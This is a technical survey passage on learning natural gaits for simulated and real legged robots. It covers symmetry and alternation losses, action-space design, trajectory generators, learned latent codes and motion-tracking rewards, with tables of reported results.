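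Adding random noise to the joints at the start makes the pose asymmetric. Abdolhosseini and colleagues found that this worked in most cases, although some characters still ended up hopping. Mirroring by phase avoids the problem because the clock determines which leg leads. Giving an ordinary symmetric policy a separate phase for each leg should help for the same reason. If the phases differ, swapping them changes the state, so the state is not its own mirror image even when the pose is symmetric.

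Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo in the Steps*, met synchronized hopping in a harder setting, a G1 crossing boxes, stakes and narrow beams. Their reward already included penalties on energy and action changes and a motion prior, yet a mirror loss on its own could still lead to hopping. Short two-footed hops are risky on small footholds, where there is little room for error on landing. The team added an alternation loss:

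$$L_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\|v\| > v_0)\,\max\big(0,\; \cos(a^L, a^R)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $a^L$ and $a^R$ are the command vectors for the left and right legs, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The loss applies only above a minimum speed $v_0$, so it doesn't stop the robot from standing still.

With the alternation loss, the share of time with both feet on the ground fell from 0.806 to 0.308, and the left and right foot contacts moved out of phase. On the box terrain, the two symmetry terms together raised the success rate from 85.0 to 96.7 percent and the share of foot contacts in the intended areas from 86.0 to 91.8 percent, over three random seeds. Because the team removed both terms at once for this comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from alternation.

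Unlike the mirror loss, the alternation loss specifies part of the gait, so it would discourage a two-footed jump even where a gap required one. A policy might also satisfy it without alternating. For example, if each leg has one command for swinging forward and one for moving sideways, commands of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) have a cosine of zero, even though they swing both legs forward together while spreading them apart. Lee and colleagues don't report this fault, and their contact measurements suggest that the robot did alternate.

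### Uneven loads and damaged bodies

A robot that carries something in one hand needs to move differently on each side. A mirror constraint allows this if the policy can observe the load, because reflecting the observation moves the load to the other hand. The constraint then only requires the policy's response to a left-hand load to mirror its response to a right-hand load. If the load is always on the right and the policy can't observe it, mirrored copies of experience are misleading, since they describe a robot with the load on its left.

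Yu and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk with ten kilograms in its right hand, a weight it could not observe directly. The humanoid still learned an uneven gait under the mirror loss, perhaps because its loaded body seldom reached the mirror images of its usual states. The team saw this as an advantage of constraining actions rather than poses. They expected that requiring symmetric poses would make the humanoid use a large torque on its right side to look even.

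Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy the mirror condition exactly and still track its commanded velocity poorly under load. For example, it could drift right with a load in the right hand and left with a load in the left hand. Their G1 policy uses a network that preserves mirror symmetry and receives an estimate of the forces and moments from the load. They trained it in matched groups of three simulated robots, one unloaded, one carrying 4 kg in the left hand and one carrying 4 kg in the right. All three received the same commands, and each lost reward if its displacement or heading over 0.4 seconds differed from the group's average. The real robot reached its goal without a collision in all 40 navigation trials with a load in one hand.

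Damage makes the body asymmetric. If a worn left knee delivers only 80 percent of the torque the policy commands, matching the right knee requires a command 25 percent larger. A strictly symmetric network can't make that adjustment unless its observations include information about the weakness. With more serious damage, a limp may be the best gait available, and a symmetry constraint would discourage it.

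For this reason, Mittal and colleagues preferred methods that encourage symmetry to networks that guarantee it. Their real ANYmal had an uneven payload and worn actuators, yet the policy trained on mirrored copies still climbed boxes in front of and behind it. They thought the flexible constraint might explain this, but they did not test a strictly symmetric network on the same robot. Ordinary wear is also much milder than a failed motor or a broken leg.

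## The action space as an implicit prior

The action space determines which movements a policy can command, whereas a mirror loss or an energy penalty only discourages some of them. The action space consists of the actions available to the policy and the rule that converts them into joint torques, $\tau = g(a, s)$. If no available action produces the torques that a gait needs, the policy can't learn that gait, however much reward it would earn.

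The action space also affects which gaits appear first in training. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the policy outputs an offset from a nominal pose for each joint's target angle, so an untrained network with outputs near zero holds the robot roughly in that pose. If those near-zero outputs were torques, the robot would collapse, and the policy would first have to learn to stand.

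### Joint targets as springs

Most learned controllers for four-legged robots output target joint angles, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024). A proportional-derivative (PD) controller at each joint then computes the torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(a - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $a$ is the target angle, $q$ and $\dot q$ are the joint's measured angle and velocity, and the gains $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the stiffness and damping. The first term pulls the joint toward the target like a spring, and the second resists movement. The joint need not reach its target. For example, a policy can press harder on the ground by choosing a target that would put the foot below the floor.

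A soft spring filters out fast commands. Suppose a joint moves a limb with moment of inertia $I$, no other forces act on it, and the damping is just enough to prevent overshoot ($k_d = 2\sqrt{k_p I}$). If the target swings back and forth $f$ times a second, the joint follows with this fraction of the target's amplitude:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (2\pi f)^2\, I / k_p}$$

*Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses stiffnesses of 20 and 50 as its low and high baselines. With an invented inertia of 0.05 kg·m², they give:

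| Frequency of the command | $k_p = 20$ | $k_p = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hertz, a stride | 91% | 96% |
| 15 hertz, a vibration | 4% | 10% |

Random exploration at 15 hertz would barely move the softer joint, so training is less likely to find a vibrating gait. But a policy can compensate with larger commands. Shaking the limb by 0.05 radians at 15 hertz requires the target to swing by about 1.2 radians at the lower stiffness and 0.5 at the higher one, with a torque of 22 newton-meters on the limb in both cases. A cap on torque or on the range of targets could therefore rule out this vibration, while low gains only make it harder to find.

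Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, tested how much controller gains restrict a policy. They trained one policy to hold a pose stiffly against random pushes despite low gains, and another to yield softly despite high gains. On several manipulation and locomotion tasks, reinforcement learning succeeded at every gain setting they tried once they had retuned its other settings, including the scale of the policy's output, which can offset the controller's filtering. Gains mattered more for transfer to hardware, where stiff, heavily damped controllers widened the gap between simulated and real motors.

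Some policies choose their own gains at every time step. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025), the policy lowered the gains in a foreleg just before the foot landed, which softened the contact. This freedom also lets a policy stiffen its joints and remove the filter whenever vibration increases its reward.

### Torques, velocities, angles and muscles

*Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2016) compared four kinds of action on a two-legged walker, a raptor and a dog, all confined to a plane. Each policy issued 60 actions a second and earned reward for following a reference motion. The networks were similar in size, and each trained on the equivalent of about six days of experience.

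A torque action applies a constant torque until the next action. A velocity action sets a target speed, and the controller applies $k_d(a - \dot q)$, which resists movement but has no spring to restore a pose. An angle action uses the PD formula. A muscle action sets an activation $a$ between 0 and 1, which produces the active force

$$F = a\,F_0\,f_l(l)\,f_v(v)$$

where $F_0$ is the muscle's maximum force, and $f_l$ and $f_v$ describe how the available force depends on its length $l$ and contraction speed $v$. Passive springs add to this force. Muscles only pull, so every joint needs an opposing pair, and the biped had 16 muscle activations to control instead of six torques.

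The table gives final scores on five of the seven motions, where 1 is the maximum:

| Motion | Torque | Velocity | Angle | Muscle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walking | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Biped running | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Raptor running | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dog bounding | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Dog rearing up | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Angle targets performed best or nearly best on every motion, and they usually learned fastest. Torque control did worst on most motions, especially with the more complex bodies, and its performance degraded faster when the policy acted less often. A PD controller keeps correcting the joint between actions, while a fixed torque keeps pushing even if the joint has already gone too far.

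These scores measure how closely a policy followed its reference, which is only part of naturalness. Peng and van de Panne thought the muscle-driven characters moved more naturally and responsively than the others, although these characters often scored no higher. The muscles had an advantage because the team spent about 50 hours tuning their properties for each character and motion. When random forces pushed the characters, the angle-target policies were among the most robust for every motion, while the muscle policy was the least robust for the running raptor.

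The torque-driven dog moved with an unnatural jitter but coped surprisingly well with bumpy ground. A fall detector ended an episode when the dog's trunk touched the ground for an extended period. Peng and van de Panne suspected that the jitter kept interrupting this contact, allowing the dog to fall without triggering the detector.

Angle targets lose much of their advantage without a reference motion. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) rewarded simulated walkers mainly for moving forward and staying up, with ten training runs per experiment. Policies with angle targets often learned faster at first but could end with less reward than torque policies. They were also more likely to get stuck standing still, because a policy can hold a standing pose and earn the survival bonus by outputting one constant set of targets. Reda and colleagues pointed out that other researchers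 had designed these benchmarks for torque control, which may have put angle targets at a disadvantage.

The body's own springs and dampers can also influence the gait. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploits Passive Body Dynamics for High-Performance Biped Robot Locomotion* (2026) compares two simulated bipeds, one with passive body dynamics and one driven by torques. Both earned close to the maximum reward at 1.5 and 2.5 meters per second, but their gaits were qualitatively different. The reward did not favor either gait, so the difference must have come from the bodies and how the policies controlled them.

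### Torque limits

Yu and colleagues set their torque limits by judging how strong each joint ought to be, and noticed that the gait was particularly sensitive to these limits. For example, their humanoid hopped when they greatly strengthened its legs, though they called this result preliminary.

A rough calculation shows how weaker legs can rule out some kinds of hopping. In any steady gait, the average upward force from the ground must equal the body's weight. If a hopping body has both feet on the ground for a fraction $d$ of the time, each leg must push with an average force of

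$$F = \frac{mg}{2d}$$

during contact. Yu and colleagues' humanoid has a mass of 76.6 kilograms and weighs about 750 newtons. If each leg could push with at most 1,000 newtons, the humanoid could hop steadily only with its feet down for at least 38 percent of the time. Doubling the limit would allow hops with the feet down for only 19 percent. The calculation doesn't explain why the humanoid hopped once it was strong enough. The mirror loss, which can itself lead to hopping, may have contributed.

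Limits can also be too low for a policy to learn. Reda and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied a walker's default limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Below some threshold the walker never learned to walk, and higher limits produced higher rewards. A designer who chose the limits by reward alone would therefore tend to set them too high for natural movement. Reda and colleagues propose high limits early in training, when the policy still has to find a gait, and lower ones later. Yu and colleagues' virtual assistant worked on the same principle.

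### Trajectory generators

A policy that sets joint targets has to learn to move the legs rhythmically. A trajectory generator provides the rhythm, and the policy adjusts it. Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, used this method on Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. Their generator computed the swing angle $S$ and extension $E$ of each leg:

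$$S = C + \alpha\cos t', \qquad E = h + A\sin t' + \kappa\cos t'$$

Here $C$ is the center of the swing, $\alpha$ sets the stride length, $h$ sets the walking height, $A$ sets how high the feet lift, and $\kappa$ is mainly for slopes. The variable $t'$ is the leg's place in its cycle, adjusted so that the foot can spend more time on the ground than in the air. Fixed offsets between the legs' cycles determine the order of the footfalls.

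At each step, the policy chose the frequency, $\alpha$ and $h$ for all the legs together. It also added a correction to each motor's target:

$$u = u_{\text{generator}} + u_{\text{policy}}$$

The policy observed only seven numbers: four readings of the body's tilt and rotation, the desired speed, and two values that encode the phase of the cycle. With 11 outputs, a linear policy had 77 weights. An evolutionary search found good weights in fewer than 1,000 simulated runs, although the reward depended only on matching the desired speed. Without the generator, the same training methods produced walking that could not keep up with changes in speed. On the real robot, every policy for slow walking worked, but the robot sometimes slipped when using the faster ones.

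Without corrections, the policy could not limp by shortening one leg's stride, because all the legs share the same settings, and it could not change the order of footfalls or vibrate faster than the generator's highest frequency. Corrections make all of these possible. Iscen and colleagues found that most of their policies kept the character of the generator's gait, and they thought this helped to avoid unrealistic behavior. But when they supplied a crude, hand-tuned bounding gait, the most stable policies largely overrode it and moved forward in jumps.

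Limiting the size of the corrections would keep the gait closer to the generator's, but it might not prevent vibration. A correction of 0.05 radians is too small to cause most limps but can still make a foot vibrate.

A central pattern generator replaces the fixed offsets with oscillators that influence each other. In a simple version with two legs, both oscillators run at the same frequency, and each adjusts its speed to approach a chosen phase difference $\phi$. The actual difference $\psi$ then follows

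$$\dot\psi = -2w\sin(\psi - \phi)$$

where $w$ is the strength of the coupling. If a disturbance delays one leg, the two gradually return to their rhythm. A policy that can set each leg's frequency separately could still break the pattern. When the frequencies differ by more than $2w$ radians per second, the coupling can no longer hold the legs in step.

*Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) describes a related controller, in which a network sets the parameters of a Fourier waveform, a sum of sine waves at multiples of the stride frequency. If such a waveform had four components and the robot took two strides a second, the basic motion would contain no frequencies above 8 hertz. Learned feedback then adjusts the motion, as in Minitaur's controller, so this limit applies only to the waveform and not to the final motion.

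The feedback is necessary because, as *Reinforcement Learning with Evolutionary Trajectory Generator* (2021) points out, generators designed by hand can reproduce animal gaits but can't adapt them to the surroundings. The generator in *How does the structure embedded in learning policy affect learning quadruped locomotion?* (2020) partly solves this by timing all four legs from the moment the front left foot lands.

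### Contact schedules in the reward

A designer can also set the timing of a gait through the reward and leave the action space alone. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, gave the two-legged robot Cassie a repeating clock with phase $\phi$. The clock assigns each foot a swing period, when force on the foot incurs a penalty, and a stance period, when moving the foot incurs a penalty. For one foot, the reward is

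$$r = C_F(\phi + \delta)\,q_F + C_v(\phi + \delta)\,q_v$$

where $q_F$ and $q_v$ increase with the foot's force and speed. The coefficient $C_F$ is −1 during swing and 0 during stance, $C_v$ is the reverse, and both change smoothly in between. The offset $\delta$ shifts one foot's schedule relative to the other's. A difference of half a cycle between the feet gives walking or running, and no difference gives hopping. The policy also receives clock signals, so it can tell which part of the schedule applies.

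A trajectory generator controls when the legs receive commands to swing, while this reward responds to actual contact. The policy can therefore shift its leg movements to suit the terrain, and Cassie ran down five steps without seeing them. But the reward's schedule influences the policy only during training, whereas a generator remains part of the controller and keeps its rhythm even in situations the policy never practiced.

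The schedule is also easier to break, because a policy can incur the penalty if another part of the reward offsets it. Siekmann and colleagues trained single gaits without much difficulty, but a policy trained on several gaits sometimes stuttered or walked asymmetrically when commanded to hop. They had to add a penalty for separating the feet during hopping.

The schedule does not address some faults. During stance, the policy is rewarded for keeping a foot still but not for putting weight on it, so it could score well while the robot leans mostly on one leg. Siekmann and colleagues also used a mirror loss, which should make this less likely, and penalized torque and rapid changes in action.

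### Learned action spaces

The designer can also learn the action space from recorded motion. A low-level controller first trains to track recordings and then stays fixed. A high-level policy chooses a latent code $z$, a list of numbers that the low-level controller, or decoder, converts into joint commands:

$$a = D(z, s)$$

*AnyBody* (2026) describes one way to build the decoder for a humanoid. A teacher policy learns to track a large motion dataset. An encoder then compresses the robot's state and the desired motion into a code, and the decoder learns to reproduce the teacher's action from that code. Training minimizes

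$$\|D(z_t, s_t) - \pi^T(s_t)\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(z_t, z_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\pi^T$ is the teacher. The second term encourages consecutive moments of a movement to have similar codes. PULSE, an earlier system, also distilled its codes from a motion tracker, according to *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026). Other systems use codes for poses instead of joint commands and leave a separate tracker to follow them, but the resulting motion is often physically infeasible.

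A good decoder makes even random exploration look like movement from the recordings. It also restricts the high-level policy to movements the decoder can produce. If the recordings don't include getting up after a fall, for example, the policy may have no latent code for it.

Peng and colleagues argued in their paper on adversarial motion priors that this restriction doesn't guarantee natural motion. The high-level policy trains only on the task reward, which doesn't depend on how the movement looks. It can output codes unlike any used to train the decoder, and the decoder's response to them is unpredictable. For example, if the training codes were 64 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, their Euclidean length would typically be about 8. A policy that output 5 for every number would produce a code of length 40, far longer than those used in training.

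In their experiment, which used the same recordings for both approaches, the latent-code policies learned new tasks faster than policies trained with an adversarial motion prior, because their exploration was more structured. But the low-level controller first needed 300 million samples, the most that any motion-prior policy used in total. Motion from both approaches looked much more lifelike than motion learned without recordings. The latent-code policies sometimes departed from the recorded style, which the team attributed to unfamiliar codes. The team compared motion quality using videos, and it was proposing the adversarial motion prior.

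An earlier system by Luo and colleagues penalized the high-level policy for choosing unfamiliar codes. Peng and colleagues objected that this constrains the codes but not the movement itself. A code learned during steady running may still produce odd movement when the body is falling sideways, and a policy that switches between two ordinary codes at every step could shake the legs.

Newer systems restrict the codes more tightly. *AnyBody* and *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) keep every code on a sphere, so a policy can't choose one with too large a norm. The spherical motion prior was trained on two hours of recorded combat. Codes drawn at random from the sphere produced stable and physically plausible movement, and the prior tracked recordings more accurately than PULSE. Random codes are an easier test than a policy that searches for the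 highest-reward sequence. Another option is a fixed vocabulary of codes, which *BAT* (2026) contrasts with continuous ones. A vocabulary rules out unfamiliar codes but still allows unfamiliar sequences. Designers can also add a KL penalty that keeps the high-level policy near a learned distribution of codes.

A latent action space can also be learned without motion data, as *FreeMusco* (2025) does for muscle-driven characters. Its high-level policy adds an adjustment to the latent code output by a pretrained network, so with zero adjustment the character moves as it did before the new task.

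The risk of unfamiliar codes also depends on how the high-level policy is trained. *VioLA* (2026) controls a humanoid through 128-number codes, half for the body and half for the hands, with a frozen low-level controller. Its policy learns to predict the codes that correspond to human and robot demonstrations. The policy can still make prediction errors, but its training does not reward codes that exploit the decoder, as training on a task reward can.

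## Tracking a reference motion

The low-level controllers behind learned action spaces often get their skills from motion tracking, which can also be used by itself as a remedy for degenerate locomotion. The policy is rewarded at every step for staying close to the current pose of a reference motion, which is a recorded or authored sequence of poses. This specifies a gait much more tightly than an energy or symmetry penalty because it covers every joint at every moment.

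### From a recording to a reference motion

Most reference motions start as motion capture, in which cameras follow markers on a performer and software fits a skeleton to them. Others come from ordinary video or from an animator who sets the key poses by hand. In *DeepMimic* (2018), Peng, Abbeel and colleagues taught simulated characters to reproduce clips of walks, runs, flips and kicks, mostly a few seconds long. They used motion capture for a humanoid and hand-animated walks for a tyrannosaur and a dragon.

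Retargeting then fits the motion to the new body, most simply by copying the joint angles. Peng and colleagues did this for a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot almost four times as heavy as their original character, and trained new policies that walked, ran and did backflips. Without retraining, the original character's running policy scored 0.013 out of 1 on Atlas, compared with 0.846 for the retrained policy.

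Copying a performer's joint angles to a robot with different proportions can make the robot's feet slide. Suppose the performer has 0.9-meter legs and takes 0.7-meter steps, and the robot's legs are 0.6 meters long. The same joint angles give the robot a step of 0.47 meters. If its pelvis still travels 0.7 meters per step, its feet have to slide the remaining 0.23 meters.

Retargeting by inverse kinematics works from positions instead. It scales the performer's key points, such as the pelvis, hands and feet, and searches for the joint angles $q$ that bring the robot's links closest to them:

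$$\min_q \sum_i w_i \,\| x_i(q) - \kappa\,\hat x_i \|^2$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the recorded position of point $i$, $\kappa$ is the scale factor, $x_i(q)$ is the position of the matching robot link, and $w_i$ is the importance of that point. The solver keeps each joint within its limits and repeats the search for every frame. With $\kappa = 0.6/0.9$, the steps and the pelvis's travel shrink by the same factor, so the feet don't have to slide.

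This calculation doesn't include forces, so the result can include movements that the robot's motors can't produce. It can also contain defects such as sudden jumps in joint angle. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) compared four sources of retargeted data and reports that such defects make tracking much harder to learn.

### The tracking reward

The reference contains poses but no torques, so the policy has to learn how to produce the motion. It also needs an input that indicates which pose is due. DeepMimic adds a phase variable to the state. The phase runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and starts again if the motion repeats. Later trackers often supply the target pose itself, or several upcoming poses. DeepMimic's phase advances at a fixed rate, so the clip doesn't pause while a character recovers from a stumble.

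The imitation reward has four terms, for pose, joint velocity, end-effectors (the hands and feet) and center of mass:

$$r^I = 0.65\,r^p + 0.1\,r^v + 0.15\,r^e + 0.1\,r^c$$

$$r^p = \exp\Big[-2\sum_j \|\hat q_j \ominus q_j\|^2\Big] \qquad r^v = \exp\Big[-0.1\sum_j \|\hat{\dot q}_j - \dot q_j\|^2\Big]$$

$$r^e = \exp\Big[-40\sum_e \|\hat p_e - p_e\|^2\Big] \qquad r^c = \exp\Big[-10\,\|\hat p_c - p_c\|^2\Big]$$

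Hats mark values from the reference. The expression $\|\hat q_j \ominus q_j\|$ is the angle in radians between the actual and recorded orientations of joint $j$, $\dot q_j$ is the joint's angular velocity, and $p_e$ and $p_c$ are positions in meters. Each term equals 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows.

The humanoid has 12 joints. With some invented errors, the reward for one time step works out as follows:

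| Term | Error | Score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Every joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) off | 0.787 | 0.511 |
| Velocity | Every joint 0.5 radians per second off | 0.741 | 0.074 |
| Hands and feet | Each 5 centimeters out of place | 0.670 | 0.101 |
| Center of mass | 3 centimeters out of place | 0.991 | 0.099 |
| Total | | | 0.785 |

If every joint were 0.2 radians off, the pose score would fall to 0.38. At 0.5 radians it would be 0.002, and a slightly better pose would barely raise it. A policy that starts far from the reference therefore gets little guidance toward it.

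### Where episodes start and end

Reference state initialization starts each training episode at a random moment of the clip, with the character in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded velocity. If every episode began at the start of a backflip, the policy would have to learn the jump before it reached the landing, and until it could land, jumping would bring less reward than staying on the ground. With random starting points, some episodes begin in mid-air or just before touchdown, so the policy can practice the landing from the outset.

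Early termination ends the episode when the torso or head touches the ground, and the character gets no reward for the remaining time, which discourages falling. It also keeps the training data from filling up with samples of the character struggling on the ground, where recovery is hard and the policy learns little about the skill.

Peng and colleagues removed each component in turn and compared the final returns, on a scale from 0 to 1:

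| Components used | Backflip | Sideflip | Spinkick | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.791 | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.980 |
| Early termination only | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.858 | 0.981 |
| Reference state initialization only | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.974 |

Without early termination, policies could end up lying on the ground and miming the movement. Without reference state initialization, the backflip policy made a small backward hop and stayed upright. Its return was still fairly close to that of the full method, so the missing flip was obvious only from watching the motion. Walking needed neither component. Most of these figures come from a single training run, though the team observed similar behavior across runs.

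### Trackers for real humanoids

DeepMimic trained a separate policy for each skill, often for several days, and ran only in simulation. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to recordings several minutes long and to a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

DeepMimic compares the hands and feet with fixed positions in the world, so if a push moves the whole body 30 centimeters sideways, the end-effector score drops practically to zero even if the pose is perfect. BeyondMimic shifts the target poses to the robot's horizontal position and turns them to match its heading, but keeps the recorded height. The robot can then drift without losing the style of the motion. BeyondMimic's reward adds four equally weighted terms for the positions, orientations, linear velocities and angular velocities of selected body parts. It also subtracts penalties for approaching joint limits,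 colliding with itself and changing actions quickly, so the method still uses some hand-written regularizers.

Long recordings contain easy and hard passages, and starting episodes uniformly across them gives a policy too much practice on the easy ones. Liao and colleagues divided each recording into one-second bins and started more episodes in the bins that led to failures, with some uniform sampling to prevent forgetting. With this adaptive sampling, policies for three long recordings could complete the whole motion after 8,000 to 10,000 training iterations. Without it, all three still failed after 30,000 iterations, at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balancing pose.

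The team picked 25 of the 40 recordings in LAFAN1, a public motion-capture dataset, and the policies completed all 25 in a second simulator. On the real robot, the team ran 29 deliberately difficult excerpts, including sprints, consecutive cartwheels and jumps with a full turn. They mention occasional failures when the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, but give no failure rate.

In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to track a whole library of motions. They started with about 700 hours of motion capture, retargeted it to the G1 and discarded movements the robot could not perform, which left 611 hours in 317,189 clips. Training took seven days on 128 GPUs. The network has 42 million parameters, while many robot controllers are small networks trained on a few GPUs.

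An attempt succeeded if the pelvis, hands and feet stayed within 25 centimeters of their reference heights. On 7,016 clips of movement types absent from training, the policy succeeded 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.0 percent for a policy trained with BeyondMimic's method on many motions at once. The two policies were trained on different data, so the gap reflects library size as well as method. In a separate test, enlarging the network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters raised the success rate from 98.0 to 99.6 percent.

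On the real G1, the policy completed 123 of 124 motions, with one attempt at each. Its average position error was 25.7 millimeters, compared with 22.3 in simulation. Transfer was weakest at the feet, where the error nearly doubled from 29.0 to 53.7 millimeters.

Later tests broadly support these success rates. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) reports 98.41 percent for the released SONIC policy on 8,802 motions from another collection, AMASS. *SONIC-K1* (2026) reports 97.4 percent on 1,985 held-out clips for a version adapted to a smaller humanoid. That version benefited greatly from more training data. Under a stricter rule that also limits foot position, it succeeded on 93.1 percent of clips, compared with 63.6 percent for an earlier policy trained on only ten clips.

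A high success rate doesn't guarantee a good gait. Feet rarely rise 25 centimeters in ordinary walking, so a robot that barely lifted them could pass SONIC's test on a walking clip. Other papers use looser rules. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026), for example, counts an attempt as a failure only if the height of the robot's root is off by more than 20 centimeters. Position error is more informative, but Luo and colleagues averaged it over successful attempts when they compared their tracker with others. *HIGenNTO* (2026) instead runs every attempt to the end of the clip, because a policy that fails early would otherwise be scored mostly on the easy opening. *HumanTracker* (2026) proposes comparing trackers with a metric fitted to human judgments.

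Newer trackers continue to reduce position error. The controller in *OneSteer* (2026) had the lowest error of the six general trackers compared, at 26.5 millimeters on AMASS motions and 22.6 millimeters on held-out recordings from the public part of SONIC's library.

### Replacing the hand-tuned reward

DeepMimic's formula has many weights and scales that someone has to choose. In *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) tried six sets of them on the same motions. One set learned slowly and tracked poorly by every measure, and another, with all the weights equal, produced visible jitter. The settings also needed retuning for a different robot.

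Their alternative, the adversarial differential discriminator (ADD), learns how to combine the errors. At each step, it collects the differences between the reference and the character into one long list:

$$\Delta_t = \phi(\hat s_t) \ominus \phi(s_t)$$

where $\phi$ extracts features such as joint positions, rotations and velocities from a state. A perfect match gives a list of zeros. The discriminator $D$ is a network that learns to output a value near 1 for the list of zeros and near 0 for the policy's actual errors, by maximizing

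$$\log D(0) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(\Delta))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\Delta D(\Delta)\|^2\big]$$

The policy's reward is $-\log(1 - D(\Delta_t))$, which is about 0.11 when $D$ is 0.1 and 0.69 when $D$ is 0.5. The reward is higher when the discriminator can't easily distinguish the policy's errors from zero.

Discriminators normally train on many examples of each class, but this one has a single positive example, the list of zeros. It could therefore learn to output 1 for exactly zero and 0 for everything else. Every imperfect motion would then earn the same reward, so the policy couldn't learn how to improve. The last term prevents this by penalizing steep slopes in the discriminator's output at the policy's errors, so that smaller errors can earn more reward than larger ones. In an experiment without this penalty, tracking errors were much larger.

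The discriminator also changes how it combines the errors during training. Once the policy matches the arms well, their errors are close to zero and no longer help the discriminator, so it relies more on the errors that remain. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a simpler problem, fitting a curve that oscillates faster and faster. As the fit improved in the slow part, the discriminator became more sensitive to errors in the fast part.

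On single clips, the average position errors over five training runs included these:

| Motion | DeepMimic reward (m) | ADD (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Run | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Backflip | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Cartwheel | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Vault over boxes | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Sideflip | 0.138 | 0.145 |

DeepMimic's average error on the cartwheel is high because about half of its runs got stuck in poor solutions. On the vault, its policies tripped and then made running motions in place. On more than an hour of motion selected from LAFAN1, the two methods had nearly equal position errors (0.029 and 0.028 meters), while an adversarial motion prior, which doesn't follow clips frame by frame, had an error of 0.438 meters.

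ADD also has characteristic failures. Its policy learned to stand still instead of doing a sideflip, and to lie down and get up again instead of rolling. Trackers often avoid such solutions by ending the episode when the pose strays too far from the reference, but the team left that rule out for all methods to keep the comparison fair. The ADD character also tracked its overall position poorly when running. The team suspected that this position had too little influence because it was only three numbers in a long list, and that the slope penalty kept the discriminator from giving it more weight.

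Some manual choices remain, including the features in the list and the strength of the slope penalty. When the team added a steering task, they multiplied the task errors by 50, which acts as a manually chosen weight. With that setting, the walking character had a velocity error of 0.27 meters per second, compared with 0.41 for the DeepMimic reward, and stayed closer to its clip.

ADD can also work without a reference motion. For a simulated Go1 robot dog, the list contained errors on 12 hand-chosen targets, such as commanded speed and body height. A robot trained with a tuned weighted sum of rewards jittered and shuffled. The robot trained with ADD lifted its feet higher and took longer strides, but followed speed commands slightly less well. Its better gait suggests that some degenerate gaits come from how designers combine reward terms as well as from what the terms measure.

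### Why tracking blocks most degenerate gaits

A reward for speed reinforces any gait that moves the body, while a tracking reward reinforces particular poses at particular times. Suppose that at mid-stride the recorded walk has one hip 0.4 radians forward, the other 0.4 radians back and one knee bent by 0.8 radians. A character vibrating along on straight legs has a summed squared error of 0.96, so its pose score is only 0.15. It would miss most of the pose reward at this point in every stride.

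Tracking also removes the incentive to exploit the simulator for speed. If the policy trains on imitation alone, it gets no reward for false speed from a contact bug, and it loses reward for outrunning the reference wherever the reward includes the body's position. A bug is useful only if it helps the character match the poses. If the clip was recorded on flat ground and the simulated ground is also flat, the recorded walk is usually feasible and close to the best-scoring behavior. Peng and colleagues found that their walking and running policies avoided many of the artifacts of earlier learned gaits, though they judged this by watching the motion.

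Smaller faults reduce DeepMimic's imitation reward less. If one hip swings 0.1 radians each way instead of 0.4, the resulting limp lowers the reward by at most about 0.11 through the pose term. A fine tremor added to correct poses mainly affects the velocity term, which has a weight of only 0.1. Trackers that run on hardware therefore usually keep a smoothness penalty.

The reward for matching poses also doesn't determine how much effort the motors use. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) varied the design of a G1 tracker and found that some choices clearly affected tracking, while others mainly changed motor effort or training complexity.

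The gait is also only as natural as the reference clip. SONIC's training library contains 9,386 clips of injured movement, as well as drunken and zombie-like walks. A tracker that follows one of these clips accurately will limp or stagger.

### When the task departs from the clip

A clip alone rarely accomplishes a task. Peng and colleagues therefore combined the imitation reward with a task reward, using weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and compared policies trained on both rewards or on just one:

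| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a target with a spinning kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Hit a target with a thrown ball | 75% | 5% | 93% |

The clip helped with the kick, presumably because it gave the policy a movement that could reach the target. With the ball, it lowered the success rate from 93 to 75 percent. Without a clip, the character ran at the target carrying the ball, which counted as a hit and worked more often than the pitch the designers intended.

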